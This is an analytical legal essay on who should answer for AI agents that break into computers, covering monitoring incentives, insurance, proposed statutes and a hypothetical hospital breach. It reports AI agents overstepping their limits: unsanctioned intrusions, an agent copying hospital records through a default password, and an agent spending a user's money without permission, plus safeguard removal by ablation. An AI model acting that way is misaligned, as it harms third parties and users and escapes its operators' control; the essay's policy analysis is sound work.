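In principle, a company that answers for everything its agent does should take full care, just as a tiger's owner should. But people notice when a tiger attacks someone, while a computer intrusion can go unnoticed for months. If only the developer's own logs reveal an intrusion, then reading them helps to prevent harm but also makes the company more likely to pay for harm it fails to prevent. Suppose some of the money spent on care pays for audits of what the agents have done:

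| Spending on care and audits | Chance that harm comes to light | Expected liability | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $3m | $3m |
| $2m | 60% | $3m | $5m |
| $5m | 100% | $1m | $6m |

Spending nothing on safety is again the cheapest option for the company, even though it is strictly liable for whatever is discovered. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, identified this effect in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994).

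*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring employees increases a company's expected fines. If the company doesn't monitor its employees, five will break the law, and the authorities have a one in five chance of discovering each offense, so the company expects one fine. If it does monitor them, only three will break the law, but each offense has a one in two chance of being discovered. The company then expects one and a half fines and also has to pay for the monitoring. A larger fine gives it even more reason not to monitor.

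Arlen and Kraakman's main remedy is to set a lower fine for companies that monitored properly and reported what they found, and a much higher one for any other company that gets caught. In the AI example, suppose the lower fine is $100 million, the same as the harm, and the higher one is $400 million. The developer's options now cost $12 million, $14 million and $6 million, so full care with audits is cheapest. The developer also has a reason to report any harm it discovers. Reporting costs $100 million for certain, while hiding the harm carries a 30 percent chance of a $400 million fine, or $120 million on average.

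Under this scheme, a company that did everything right still pays the lower fine. Arlen and Kraakman want it to bear the full cost of its business, for the same reason that Shavell wants taxi fares to include the cost of accidents. They would use strict liability to make companies prevent wrongdoing, because companies know their own operations best, and legal duties to make them monitor and report. This division fits the case of AI developers fairly well, because a judge can hardly decide how a company should have trained its model but can find out whether anyone investigated an alarm.

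The analogy between employees and software is imperfect here. Monitoring deters employees because they fear dismissal or prosecution, but an AI agent faces neither. Monitoring an agent prevents harm only if the developer acts on the results, for instance by stopping the agent mid-task or retraining it. But successful retraining corrects every future copy of the agent at once, which no employer can do with its staff. Monitoring may therefore prevent more harm among AI agents than among employees, and if so, developers have less reason to avoid it than Arlen's examples suggest.

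### The forum that tried to moderate

American courts created a similar problem for online services in the 1990s. CompuServe carried a newsletter on one of its forums without reviewing it first, and a competitor of the newsletter sued for libel. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared the company to a bookstore, which is liable for a libelous book only if it knows or has reason to know what the book says. The judge ruled for CompuServe because it neither knew nor had reason to know what the newsletter said.

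Prodigy, another online service, advertised itself as suitable for families. It set rules for messages, appointed people to enforce them and used software to screen out offensive words. In 1994 a user of its financial forum accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge reasoned that Prodigy had chosen to control what appeared on its forums, and so compared it to a newspaper, which is legally responsible for what it prints.

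Each analogy is reasonable on its own, since a bookseller can't read every book and an editor who selects a newspaper's contents should be responsible for them. But an online service that considered both rulings would have concluded that reading no messages was legally safer than trying to remove the worst ones and missing some.

Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. Under it, an online service is generally not treated as the publisher of what its users post, and removing material in good faith doesn't make it liable. This ended the penalty for moderating by cutting the share of the harm that services had to pay for to roughly zero, whether they moderated or not. In terms of Shavell's model, services no longer had a legal reason to avoid looking for harmful material, but they also had little legal reason to spend money on dealing with what they found. Arlen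 and Kraakman's approach would have kept them liable and reduced the penalty for those that moderated well.

AI developers have a weaker case for such an immunity than forums do, because a forum's users write the libels, whereas the developer builds the software that carries out the intrusion. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses an alternative in which AI companies receive immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. The public would at least get something in return, though victims might still have to bear their own losses.

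### Records that help and hurt

Prosecutors use companies' own monitoring against them. Arlen and Kraakman mention Princeton Newport, a trading firm whose records led the government to suspect an employee of illegal trading. Investigators then found evidence against the firm in its documents and recordings of traders' phone calls. AI developers keep far more detailed records, because an agent's log can include every command it gave and much of its written reasoning. Mukherjee and Chang note that courts admit internal safety reports as proof of what a company knew or could foresee. They also argue that a company with safety logs has a duty to act on them.

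After the intrusions of July 2026, Cohen and fellow lawyers nevertheless recommended that companies document every decision about an agent's safeguards before making it, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the plan. They think such a record can be an effective defense against a charge of recklessness.

A written risk assessment can help a company defend itself if the reasoning in it was good, but it also proves that the company knew about the risk. Advice to write one is most useful to a company that thinks carefully and acts on its conclusions. Other companies may be tempted to write a persuasive memo instead of building a secure test environment, because the memo costs far less. A court should therefore ask whether the containment measures described in the document existed and whether anyone checked them.

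Anthropic searched its logs and published what it found without a court order, which seems to contradict the idea that developers benefit from ignorance. Anthropic may have done this partly because OpenAI had just disclosed its own incident, so outsiders were more likely to ask other developers about theirs, and hiding an intrusion had become riskier. The legal risk of looking was also fairly low, since learning of the intrusions afterward could not make them intentional, though the findings could count against Anthropic after another incident. A developer with less of a safety reputation to protect might have chosen differently.

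Legislatures have sometimes tried to encourage such searches by keeping the results out of court. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had some form of privilege for companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman object that the privilege also protects the employees responsible for the pollution, because prosecutors can't use the audit against them either. If a privilege for AI logs kept the details of failures secret, other developers would also have fewer published reports like Anthropic's to learn from.

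### A developer with $20 million

Strict liability works only if the developer can pay. Suppose the developer in the example owns $20 million. An accident still does $100 million of harm, but the company can't lose more than it has. If it is liable for all the harm, as a tiger's owner would be, spending nothing on care costs it $2 million, while its other two options cost $3 million and $5.2 million, so it spends nothing. It would need to be able to pay at least $75 million before full care became its cheapest option.

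Arlen and Kraakman cite a study of organizations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990, in which 35.7 percent could not afford to compensate for the harm they had done. Some conceivable accidents would bankrupt even the largest AI developers. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once a possible disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster could be ten times larger.

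Compulsory insurance is one answer. If the developer must insure itself for the full $100 million, an insurer that can judge its level of care would charge about $10 million, $5 million or $1 million depending on that level, so full care would again be cheapest. An insurer that couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones would charge them all the same, and the developer would gain nothing by taking care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for advanced AI, adds that insurers can police only the harms that developers are liable for, and argues that liability without proof of fault generally makes insurance work better. By February 2026, Weil was proposing insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

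Weil would make companies pay for the risk of disasters that no insurer could cover, and would do so after near misses. If an AI system running a drug trial manipulated people into taking part, those who fell ill could sue for their injuries. If the case suggested that the same system could have caused a catastrophe, Weil would add punitive damages for that larger risk. This depends on there being enough near misses. With 1,000 for every catastrophe, he calculates, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages would fall far short for the most extreme risks.

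A practical weakness of this plan is that it depends on victims suing. OpenAI's own report called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", as Slabe notes, but Hugging Face did not sue, so no court could award damages. Weil has also conceded, in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that his plan could lead companies to eliminate near misses without doing much about catastrophes. He would address this by basing damages on how closely the small harm is connected to the larger risk. A court might find that connection very hard to estimate, particularly with the defendant's experts disputing every step.

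### Reputation, regulation and overcaution

Companies also take care for reasons unrelated to courts. Haykel describes how, in February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission. That was embarrassing even without a lawsuit, since people won't buy an agent that wastes their money. But a competitor whose website the agent breaks into can't take its business elsewhere, because it isn't a customer. Arlen and Kraakman point out that reputational damage also works much like a fixed fine. It hurts a company only when the harm becomes known, so it can give the company the same reason not to look for harm its agent has caused.

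Regulators can require precautions before anyone suffers harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares this approach with liability. Liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm or may never face a lawsuit. AI development has all of these features, so Shavell's comparison doesn't clearly favor either approach. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil rejects the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. His argument is strongest for precautions that only a developer understands. It is much weaker for hidden intrusions, because someone has to look for them before anyone can sue.

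Heavy penalties can also discourage useful work. In the audit example, a single fine above $250 million for every developer would make full care the cheapest option, so two levels of fine would be unnecessary. At $300 million, though, a careful developer's costs would be $8 million, while the cost to society would be only $6 million. The developer would withdraw an agent worth $7 million to its users, even though the agent did more good than harm. This would not happen if a careful company that reports were fined only the amount of the harm it caused.

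In reply to the general worry that liability will slow innovation, Weil argues that it slows a developer only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, and that the developer should slow down then. This assumes that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits. If an AI agent helps to discover a drug that other companies later copy, the developer earns little from the copies but would still pay in full for the agent's accidents. Governments already subsidize valuable research, and that seems a better remedy than making accident victims pay for it.

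### Fines for companies and prison for people

A fine gives a company a reason to spend more on safety, but it may have little effect on the people who run the company. A manager who skips a safety test might get a bonus for finishing early and leave before the company is fined. Fining her directly doesn't necessarily help, since companies tend to cover what their staff may owe for accidents, either by reimbursing them or by paying them more, though they can't reimburse anyone for a year in prison. Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, concludes that deterring corporate crime generally requires the state to punish both companies and individuals.

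The threat of prison, however, can discourage employees from reading audits. Serious offenses usually depend on what a person knew, so an employee is in much the same position as a dog's owner. An engineer who reads the logs and sees that an agent is breaking into computers may commit a crime if she lets it continue, while a colleague who never opens the logs is probably just careless. The company might therefore pay for excellent audits that nobody wants to read. To prevent this, prosecutors could apply the principle of the two fines to individuals. They would promise not to charge an engineer who promptly stops the agent and reports what she saw, and reserve prison for those who knew and carried on.

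## Statutes that would replace the analogy

A promise not to prosecute means little when prosecutors have no offense to charge, and no existing offense clearly fit the intrusions of 2026. Legislatures can write one, as the Reichstag did for stolen electricity and the UK Parliament did for hacking. Unlike a judge working by analogy, they can also choose how careless a company must be to be guilty, who has to prove it and how heavy the penalty is. A new offense would apply only to later conduct, so it would not allow a conviction for the attack on Hugging Face.

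### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents. He argued that agents are products, and that companies that build them recklessly should be held responsible if the agents shut down a bank or a hospital emergency room, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA.

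葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for operators and developers. Both would face criminal and civil liability:

- An operator is liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss.
- A developer is liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.

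The word "recklessly" is puzzling in the operator's test, because the law doesn't attribute a state of mind to an agent. Roll Call describes this part of the bill as liability for reckless deployment, which makes more sense because the operator is then the one being reckless. The clause adds little if the operator must know that its agent will cause damage, since someone who starts an agent knowing that it will break in is close to guilty already. But if taking a known risk is enough, the clause would cover a wholesaler that had watched its agent try leaked passwords on other sites and started it anyway. The CFAA's existing recklessness offense doesn't cover that wholesaler, because it still requires intentional entry. A wholesaler that honestly expected its agent to read only public pages would be innocent on either reading.

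For developers, the part about capability excludes few cases. Almost any agent that can write and run software can do some hacking, and after the summer of 2026 no large developer could plausibly deny having reason to know that. Most cases would therefore depend on the safeguards. The words "should have known" still prevent a developer from escaping liability by not testing.

The bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general take operators and developers to court. The Justice Department normally prosecutes federal crimes, so the states would presumably bring civil suits, as they can under the law against ticket bots. The states' power to sue could matter a good deal, since 15 states had demanded records from OpenAI by the end of August, while federal prosecutors had charged nobody.

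The CFAA already lets victims sue, but only someone who has violated it. A new offense for careless developers would probably let victims sue them too, unless Congress limited such suits. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, the law professor who compared the agents to OpenAI employees, proposed adding an explicit right to sue developers and deployers to the act.

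The bill had made little progress by early October. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on October 1 that the senators had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse described only plans to do so. The bill also faced opposition in Hawley's own party. Most Republicans on his subcommittee stressed competition with China, and that week the White House had AI executives sign a voluntary safety commitment, which President Trump called "morally binding". Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that other senators were negotiating a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

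### Failing to prevent a crime

A failure-to-prevent offense is a crime that an organization commits when wrongdoing occurs on its behalf, unless it proves that it had reasonable safeguards. The UK Parliament created one for bribery in 2010 and later added tax evasion. Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 extended the idea to fraud, with effect from September 2025. The prosecution must prove that:

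1. The organization is large, meaning that it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets.
2. A person associated with it, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary, committed fraud.
3. That person intended to benefit the organization or its clients.

The organization is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud or that nobody could reasonably have expected it to have any. Its managers need not have known about the fraud. The only penalty is an unlimited fine.

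Section 199 would not cover an AI agent's conduct. It requires a "person" who commits fraud, so someone must have a guilty mind. It also does not list computer intrusion among its offenses. Parliament wrote it for cases in which an employee is guilty but prosecutors cannot easily attribute the crime to the company.

Slabe proposes an offense that would keep the due diligence defense but would not require a guilty person. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system, and that the system caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Deployment would include internal use, so OpenAI could not defend itself by saying it had only been running a test. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

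Slabe argues for making this a crime even though victims can already sue, because damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction condemns what the company did. A criminal court could also order the company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation and make it build a safety program under supervision. Those orders would address the cause of the harm more directly than a fine, although a legislature could give a regulator similar powers without requiring a criminal trial.

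The reversed burden of proof is the most valuable part of the proposal. In an ordinary prosecution, a developer that never read its logs leaves the prosecutor with little evidence. Under Slabe's offense, the same developer would have little evidence for its own defense, so it would have much less reason to avoid reading them. Developers would still be tempted to produce impressive documents.

The first half of the offense needs more work because it requires a defendant to have both developed and deployed the system, which leaves out nearly all operators. The wholesaler did not build its agent, so it could ignore every warning and commit no offense. The harm threshold is also hard to set. One high enough to keep trivial accidents out of court might exclude the attack that prompted the proposal, in which Hugging Face had to rebuild servers but the agents did little lasting damage.

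### Rats in the warehouse

Slabe cites two U.S. Supreme Court decisions to show that his idea has some basis in American law. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers, relabeled them and shipped them to customers. Some shipments were mislabeled or adulterated. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about his company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Court upheld his conviction 5–4. It held that the federal food and drug law covered people with a responsible share in the shipment, even if they were unaware of any wrongdoing.

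John Park, the defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975), was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse late in 1971 and wrote to him. When they returned in March 1972, the building was cleaner, but they still found signs of rodents and some contaminated food. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent such violations and the law required him to use it. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation would have had a defense.

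Rats did the damage at Acme, and the courts asked only what the person in charge could have done about them, regardless of anyone's intent. These cases fit an AI agent better than respondeat superior does because they do not depend on finding a guilty employee.

The food cases support the proposal less well on the burden of proof. Park only had to produce some evidence that he was powerless, and the government would then have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not. Under Slabe's proposal, the company would have to prove its own care. Congress could probably require that, since in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a murder defendant prove a defense that reduced the crime to manslaughter. The stakes in the food cases were also small, with Park's fines totaling $250.

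Slabe's more recent American example is TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 to failing to maintain an adequate program against money laundering. The case shows that Congress will punish a company for poor safeguards, but the offense required a willful failure. An AI developer that simply did not think hard enough about its test environment would not have acted willfully.

### Blaming the software

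California has already legislated, though only for civil cases. Since January 2026, AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* cites a Canadian example of this kind of argument, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal held the airline responsible.

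A California Assembly committee analysis of AB 316 warned that courts might struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blameworthiness to AI. AB 316 does not resolve that difficulty. A claimant suing for negligence must still prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, was careless, and caused a loss, and one suing over a defective product must still prove the defect. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may still argue that others were at fault.

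Under AB 316, a developer cannot argue, "The agent did it, not us", but it can argue that no careful company would have expected the agent to do it. Judges will sometimes find these arguments hard to separate. Most developers with competent lawyers would have chosen the second one anyway, since the Canadian tribunal rejected the first without a statute requiring it to. AB 316 therefore mainly saves claimants from having to litigate a weak defense.

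In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) discuss Gervais and Nay's work and stress that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. That is right, but rejecting autonomy as an excuse does not establish that anyone was at fault. Some proposals would go further. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would lower the barriers to third-party lawsuits against AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Semafor). Ohm told senators that developers and deployers should be strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident kills or seriously injures someone.

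### A careful developer and a hospital

Suppose a medical billing company uses an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent's developer ran 2,000 trial tasks before selling it. In a few, the agent tried leaked passwords, so the developer retrained it and added a filter that blocks any login page the customer hasn't approved. The developer documented all this and had an outside firm check the filter.

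The billing company asks the agent to find missing insurance details for 300 patients. The agent finds that a hospital's backup server still has its factory password. The server has no login page, so the filter doesn't flag the access. The agent copies 40,000 records, which nobody at either company expected.

| Law | The developer | The billing company | What more testing would bring the developer |
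|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Liable only if its safeguards were not reasonable | Not liable, because it had no warning | Better evidence that its safeguards were reasonable |
| Section 199 | Not guilty, because no person committed fraud | Not guilty, for the same reason | Nothing |
| Slabe's offense | Guilty if the harm passes the threshold, unless it proves reasonable precautions | Not covered, because it did not develop the agent | Evidence that it needs for its defense |
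| AB 316 | Cannot blame the agent, but pays only if it was careless or the agent was defective | Cannot blame the agent, but pays only if it was careless | Evidence of care, and records that the hospital can use against it |

More testing might also have prevented the break-in. If another month of trials would have included servers without login pages, the hospital and the prosecutor will argue that a reasonable developer would have run them. The developer will reply that after any accident, someone can name a test that would have prevented it. A judge should ask whether other developers knew of this weakness at the time and what the extra month would have cost.

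Testing mostly helps the developer under the Hawley–Murphy bill, though it was a liability under the one-free-bite rule for dogs. The developer's own trials prove that it knew its agent could hack, but a developer that ran no trials should have known the same thing and would have no safeguards to show.

Once the safeguards are clearly reasonable, however, none of these laws gives the developer a reason to test further, even if more testing would benefit society on balance. The hospital and its patients would then bear the loss. Strict liability in tort would make the developer pay, as the owner of a tiger must. Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability where the aim is compensation, and that rule could operate alongside his offense. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between strict liability and a duty to take reasonable precautions a core dispute,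 but a legislature could use the first for damages and the second for punishment.

### Prison for carelessness

According to 葉, Murphy said that executives could go to jail if their companies' agents cause damage. Under a "should have known" test, an executive could be convicted without ever having thought about the risk. Many criminal lawyers object to imprisoning such people, because someone who didn't notice a danger has not chosen to do wrong. The Model Penal Code partly addresses this objection by limiting criminal negligence to gross departures from what a reasonable person would do, so the ordinary carelessness that can make someone liable for damages is not enough.

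Legislatures sometimes make negligence punishable by prison. Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offenses in Australia, under which officers can face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a worker's death. Those laws require a death, while the Hawley–Murphy bill would apply to computer damage or loss.

Courts have imposed harsher penalties under American food law than the $250 fine in Park. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose Iowa egg company had caused a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated. One of the two judges in the majority agreed only because he found that they had been negligent, and the third judge dissented.

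Slabe avoids most of this problem by charging only the company. He also rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. He adds that dangerous activities under strict liability, such as transporting nuclear waste, usually have narrow benefits, while AI has many uses, which punishing careful developers would discourage.

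It seems best to fine companies for negligence and reserve prison for people who knew of a danger, with an exception for gross negligence that kills someone. Engineers would still be personally safer if they never opened the logs, but a company that risks a large fine for what it should have known has good reason to make them look.

### How much care is reasonable

The Hawley–Murphy bill's test for developers and Slabe's defense both use the word "reasonable" instead of listing required precautions. A developer can't know in advance what a jury will think reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

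The British bribery offense shows that this worry is real. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees, whose managing director had paid bribes to win contracts. A new chief executive had discovered the payments, stopped another and reported the matter to the police. Skansen argued that a small company working from one office needed only simple controls, but the jury was not persuaded. By then the company was dormant and had no assets, so the court imposed no punishment. The case would still discourage a developer deciding whether to report a break-in.

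A statute can reduce the uncertainty without specifying every detail. The British government must publish guidance on preventing fraud, and American regulators could do the same for testing AI agents. Skansen was convicted despite reporting promptly, so Congress could also provide that prompt reporting counts in a company's favor.

Some uncertainty can even encourage testing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its agent will cause serious harm and a 70 percent chance that a jury would then accept its safeguards. If the jury would otherwise impose a $100 million fine, the expected fine is $1.5 million. If another $1 million of testing lowered the chance of harm to 3 percent and raised the chance of acceptance to 90 percent, the expected fine would fall to $300,000, a saving of $1.2 million. The developer would have this incentive only if it expected more testing to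 make juries more likely to accept its safeguards, and it would not pay for the testing if verdicts looked random.

Small developers may find such tests hard to afford. Section 199 spares them by applying only to large organizations, but the number of employees is a poor guide to what an AI agent can do. Ten people can build an agent on a powerful model that someone else trained. A threshold based on the agent's abilities would make more sense, and courts could still expect simpler paperwork from small developers.

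Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a more serious objection, because users can remove the safeguards through a process called ablation. If "reasonable safeguards" meant safeguards that users cannot remove, publishing a capable model might always be an offense. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they improve defense and transparency. Axios asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud provider's computers and harms another company.

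Courts should judge each party by what it controlled. A developer controls the release, so a court can ask whether the developer first tested how easily people could remove the safeguards. Someone who removes them and runs the result has made a new and more dangerous product. AB 316 already treats people who modify an AI system like those who develop it, at least in denying both the same excuse. The Hawley–Murphy bill would work better with a similar rule.

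### Should the hacking law mention AI at all?

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department lawyer who would not bring a CFAA charge over these intrusions, also doubted that amending the act would help. He told CyberScoop that laws like the CFAA are supposed to be "technology neutral". Legislators have good reasons for that policy. The German electricity act of 1900 covers only power taken through certain conductors, while the UK's Computer Misuse Act has lasted partly because it leaves "computer" undefined. A clause about "AI agents" could start disputes over which programs qualify.

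Congress could instead write a neutral clause that punishes anyone who builds or runs a program without reasonable safeguards, if they should know that the program can enter other people's computers by itself and it does so. The clause would cover OpenAI's agents as well as a student's worm that escaped from a laboratory network through a forgotten cable.

But it would also cover many security researchers, who write programs that break into computers to find flaws. Bailey helped develop the policies that moved the Justice Department away from prosecuting such people when they act in good faith. The intent requirement protects researchers better than a neutral negligence offense, under which a researcher whose tool escaped his control would have to hope that a prosecutor followed those policies and that a jury approved of his precautions.

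A narrow clause is therefore easier to defend for AI agents than it was for electricity, provided Congress puts it in a separate section and leaves the CFAA's intent requirement unchanged for everyone else. Congress would have to define "AI agent" carefully, probably by whether the program chooses its own targets or methods, and the Cornell worm would still be a borderline case.
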